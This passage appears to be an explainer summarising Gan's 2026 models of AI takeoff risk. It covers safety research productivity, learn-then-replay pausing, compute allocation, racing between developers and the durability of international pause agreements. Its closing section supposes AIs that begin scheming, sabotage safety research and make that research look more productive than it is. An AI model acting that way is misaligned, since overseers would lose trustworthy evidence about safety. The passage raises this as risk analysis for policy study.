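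2. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. All of them together take 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, so productivity can't be lower than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

At a productivity of 0.57, a month of ordinary safety research removes 4.8% of later danger instead of 8.3%. A government that can't rule out lower productivity can't make both promises, whatever rules it writes. Even 0.57 is too optimistic a minimum, because the calculation puts all computing power into safety for 30 months and leaves none for building the AI.

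### Learn, then replay

Gan's solution is "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't advance capability. It then follows the original 18-month schedule exactly, one year late.

This works because computing power keeps growing. After a year the developer has four times as much, so 12.5% of it equals 50% of what it had a year earlier. The developer can keep capabilities research on the old schedule with that 12.5%, which leaves 87.5% for safety.

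Under the plan, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 0.69 and 2% at the fitted value. Gan compares the 8% with the 75% chance at full speed, but the 75% assumes the fitted productivity. If safety research were less productive, the chance at full speed would be higher, reaching 93.5% at half the fitted productivity, so the comparison somewhat understates the plan's benefit.

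Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. The five-year loss looks modest because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the value comes in later years.

If the government could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a version that gives up fewer services would be enough. The developer would learn for 7.5 months and then give 21% of its computing power to capabilities research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This would lose 4.1% of five years of services and leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a plan that works nor proves that none exists.

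Without a deadline, the same formulas show how much delay the ceiling would require at other productivities. The last column comes from Gan's simulations of a developer that serves customers throughout and slows down only when the monthly risk reaches the ceiling:

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Least delay any plan could need | Learn-then-replay, nothing for customers | Slowing down only at the ceiling |
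|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 16 months | 22.5 months | 33 months |
| 0.25 | 51 months | 62.5 months | 76 months |

Halving the productivity of safety research more than doubles the delay needed. If productivity is a quarter of the fitted value, a developer that waited until it reached the ceiling before slowing down would need more than six years of delay and still face a 98.6% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the 97.9% at full speed. A risk that is tolerable in any one month can add up to an intolerable total over many months. Even when a developer keeps both promises, the ceiling alone guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77%.

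### What the model assumes about the speedup ratio

Gan doesn't use the speedup ratio, a/c, but the main scenario implies that it falls steeply. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, capabilities research is 28 times as fast as at the start, with a factor of 10 from better AI and a factor of 2.8 from eight times the computing power. Safety research doesn't speed up during the takeoff. If AI initially made both fields ten times as fast as they would be without it, by the end it would make capabilities research 100 times as fast and safety research still ten times, so the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.1.

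At full speed, the developer therefore gains 84% of its safety knowledge while AI crosses the first half of the capability range. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half, which AI crosses in about three months.

A constant yield assumes that better AI doesn't make safety research more productive, and that how much developers learn per month depends on the share of computing power they devote to safety, not the amount. Under the second assumption, developers would learn no more per month from 5% of eight times as many chips than from 5% of the original number. That is hard to accept once AIs do much of the research, because more chips can run more AI researchers. Human review or slow experiments could limit the increase in yield, but probably wouldn't prevent it entirely.

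Gan tests other possibilities. The table shows the range of productivities within which the answer is unknown, again relative to the fitted value:

| Assumption about safety research | Both promises are impossible below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant yield | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Yield triples during the takeoff | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Constant yield, but half of early knowledge stops applying by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

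A rising yield barely helps learn-then-replay, because the developer does much of its learning with the weakest AI. With a rising yield, a plan that does more of its learning later might succeed even if safety research is much less productive. If half of the early knowledge stops applying to stronger systems, learn-then-replay needs safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

The assumptions matter even more for a developer that slows down only at the ceiling. With a constant yield, a year of delay at the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 65%. If the yield triples, the same delay lowers it to 10%, and if learning grows with total computing power, the delay lowers it to about 1%. Gan adjusts the ceiling in each case so that the developer uses exactly a year. The speedup that automation gives safety research can therefore matter more than several extra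 months of delay.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, whereas the AI 2040 roadmap would have a company pause late. If the developer moves its computing power from capabilities to safety during the pause and then resumes the original schedule, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%. Pausing becomes less valuable as the takeoff goes on, because the AI already in use is more dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. After month 16.7, even a short pause of this kind adds more risk than it removes.

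The case for an early pause depends partly on the yield being constant, but tripling the yield alone doesn't change the best starting date. That date moves to month 9.2 only if half of early knowledge also stops applying to the final systems. In that case, waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

This challenges plans that save their whole lead for the end, but not decisively, because those plans rely on AIs that could speed up alignment research much more than threefold between the start of the takeoff and the pause. Gan doesn't test a rise that large.

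### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Developers can do more safety research without slowing capabilities research by taking computing power from customers. This raises a without changing c. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares slowing capabilities research with taking computing power from customers, based on how much each improves safety for a given loss to customers.

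Slowing capabilities research also hurts customers, because they get better models later and the developer takes longer to switch its research chips to serving them. In the main scenario, customers lose less if the developer takes the computing power directly from them. If they give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and most of the extra safety research comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. The best policy Gan tests that also slows capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one additional percentage point.

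The answer reverses if capabilities research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to something other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capabilities research, Anthropic should take computing power from research first.

### What competition does to the two speedups

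The analysis so far assumes a single developer that follows the rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers three developers competing for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

Developers who together chose one pace for everybody would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total hazard by 0.0025. A racing developer would accept it only if it lowered the hazard by 0.083, 33 times as much. If the developers race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

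Because Gan sets the strength of the competition so that racing developers choose the 18-month pace, the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. It does show how strong their incentives would have to be, and that one company's restraint would do much less than a common rule. If one developer slowed to the common pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they give to capabilities research from 50% to only 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

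More productive safety research also encourages developers to race. If it became 25% more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But each developer would have less to fear from going faster, so they would raise the share for capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and commits them to safety controls and outside audits, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Even if it led every developer to use 25% of its computing power for safety, racing developers would use the rest for capabilities research, and the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 54%. If the developers also shared a limit on how fast they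 develop AI, it would be 4%.

Publishing every capabilities discovery immediately would also slow the race in this model, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some work private or publish it late, and foreign rivals would read the published work too.

### Why a pause agreement weakens as computing power grows

If only the leader's government imposes a risk ceiling, the leader slows down late in the takeoff, just as AI becomes most dangerous, and a rival country catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan estimates that this raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere from 80% to 97%.

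An agreement can reduce the risk much more. If both countries stop capabilities research for 12 months and continue safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%. With a 24-month pause, it falls to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

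Each country also needs time to respond if the other breaks the agreement. Gan's follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

During the pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. A secret project that starts later can therefore catch up faster:

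| Months into the pause | Time a secret project needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors need a higher chance of discovering a secret project quickly. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Requiring both countries to do equally good safety research, and checking that they do, extends the agreement to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting.

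These dates could easily change, because Gan chose the benefits and inspection costs for illustration. When Gan uses the simulated risks from the main scenario instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

The response time shrinks whatever benefits and costs are chosen. This is a problem for AI 2040's Plan A, which calls for a pause of at least five years. In the model, response times shrink only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would largely solve the problem, provided inspectors could find secret chips.

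### Forecasts in place of measurements

Gan says the scenario shows what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and doesn't estimate the real risk. The judgment about safety productivity is especially indirect, because the group estimated the effect of a whole system of regulation and Gan attributes that effect to a pause. If regulation would work mainly by making companies more careful, a year of safety research might achieve much less than the scenario assumes.

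The 75% is also disputed. Samotsvety Forecasting, another group of forecasters, estimated a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Gan finds that lower estimates leave the minimum productivities at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because the ceiling in those calculations falls along with the estimated danger. If the risk at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the minimum of 0.57 would fall to about 0.35.

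The model also has no point at which AIs start scheming. In it, danger rises smoothly with capability, and safety research always produces real knowledge. In practice, AIs might sabotage some of the research after the early trustworthy window.

Learn-then-replay offers some protection against this, because much of the learning comes early. Suppose productivity is 0.69 and AIs begin scheming halfway through the capability range, so that all later safety research is worthless. The developer loses only about three months of learning, and the monthly risk ends up 57% above the ceiling. But if half of what it had learned by then also did not apply to scheming AIs, the risk would end up about 13 times the ceiling. Neither figure includes any extra danger from the scheming itself.

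Better evidence about safety productivity would make both promises much easier to keep. But AIs would probably produce much of that evidence, and a scheming AI would have a reason to make safety research look more productive than it was.
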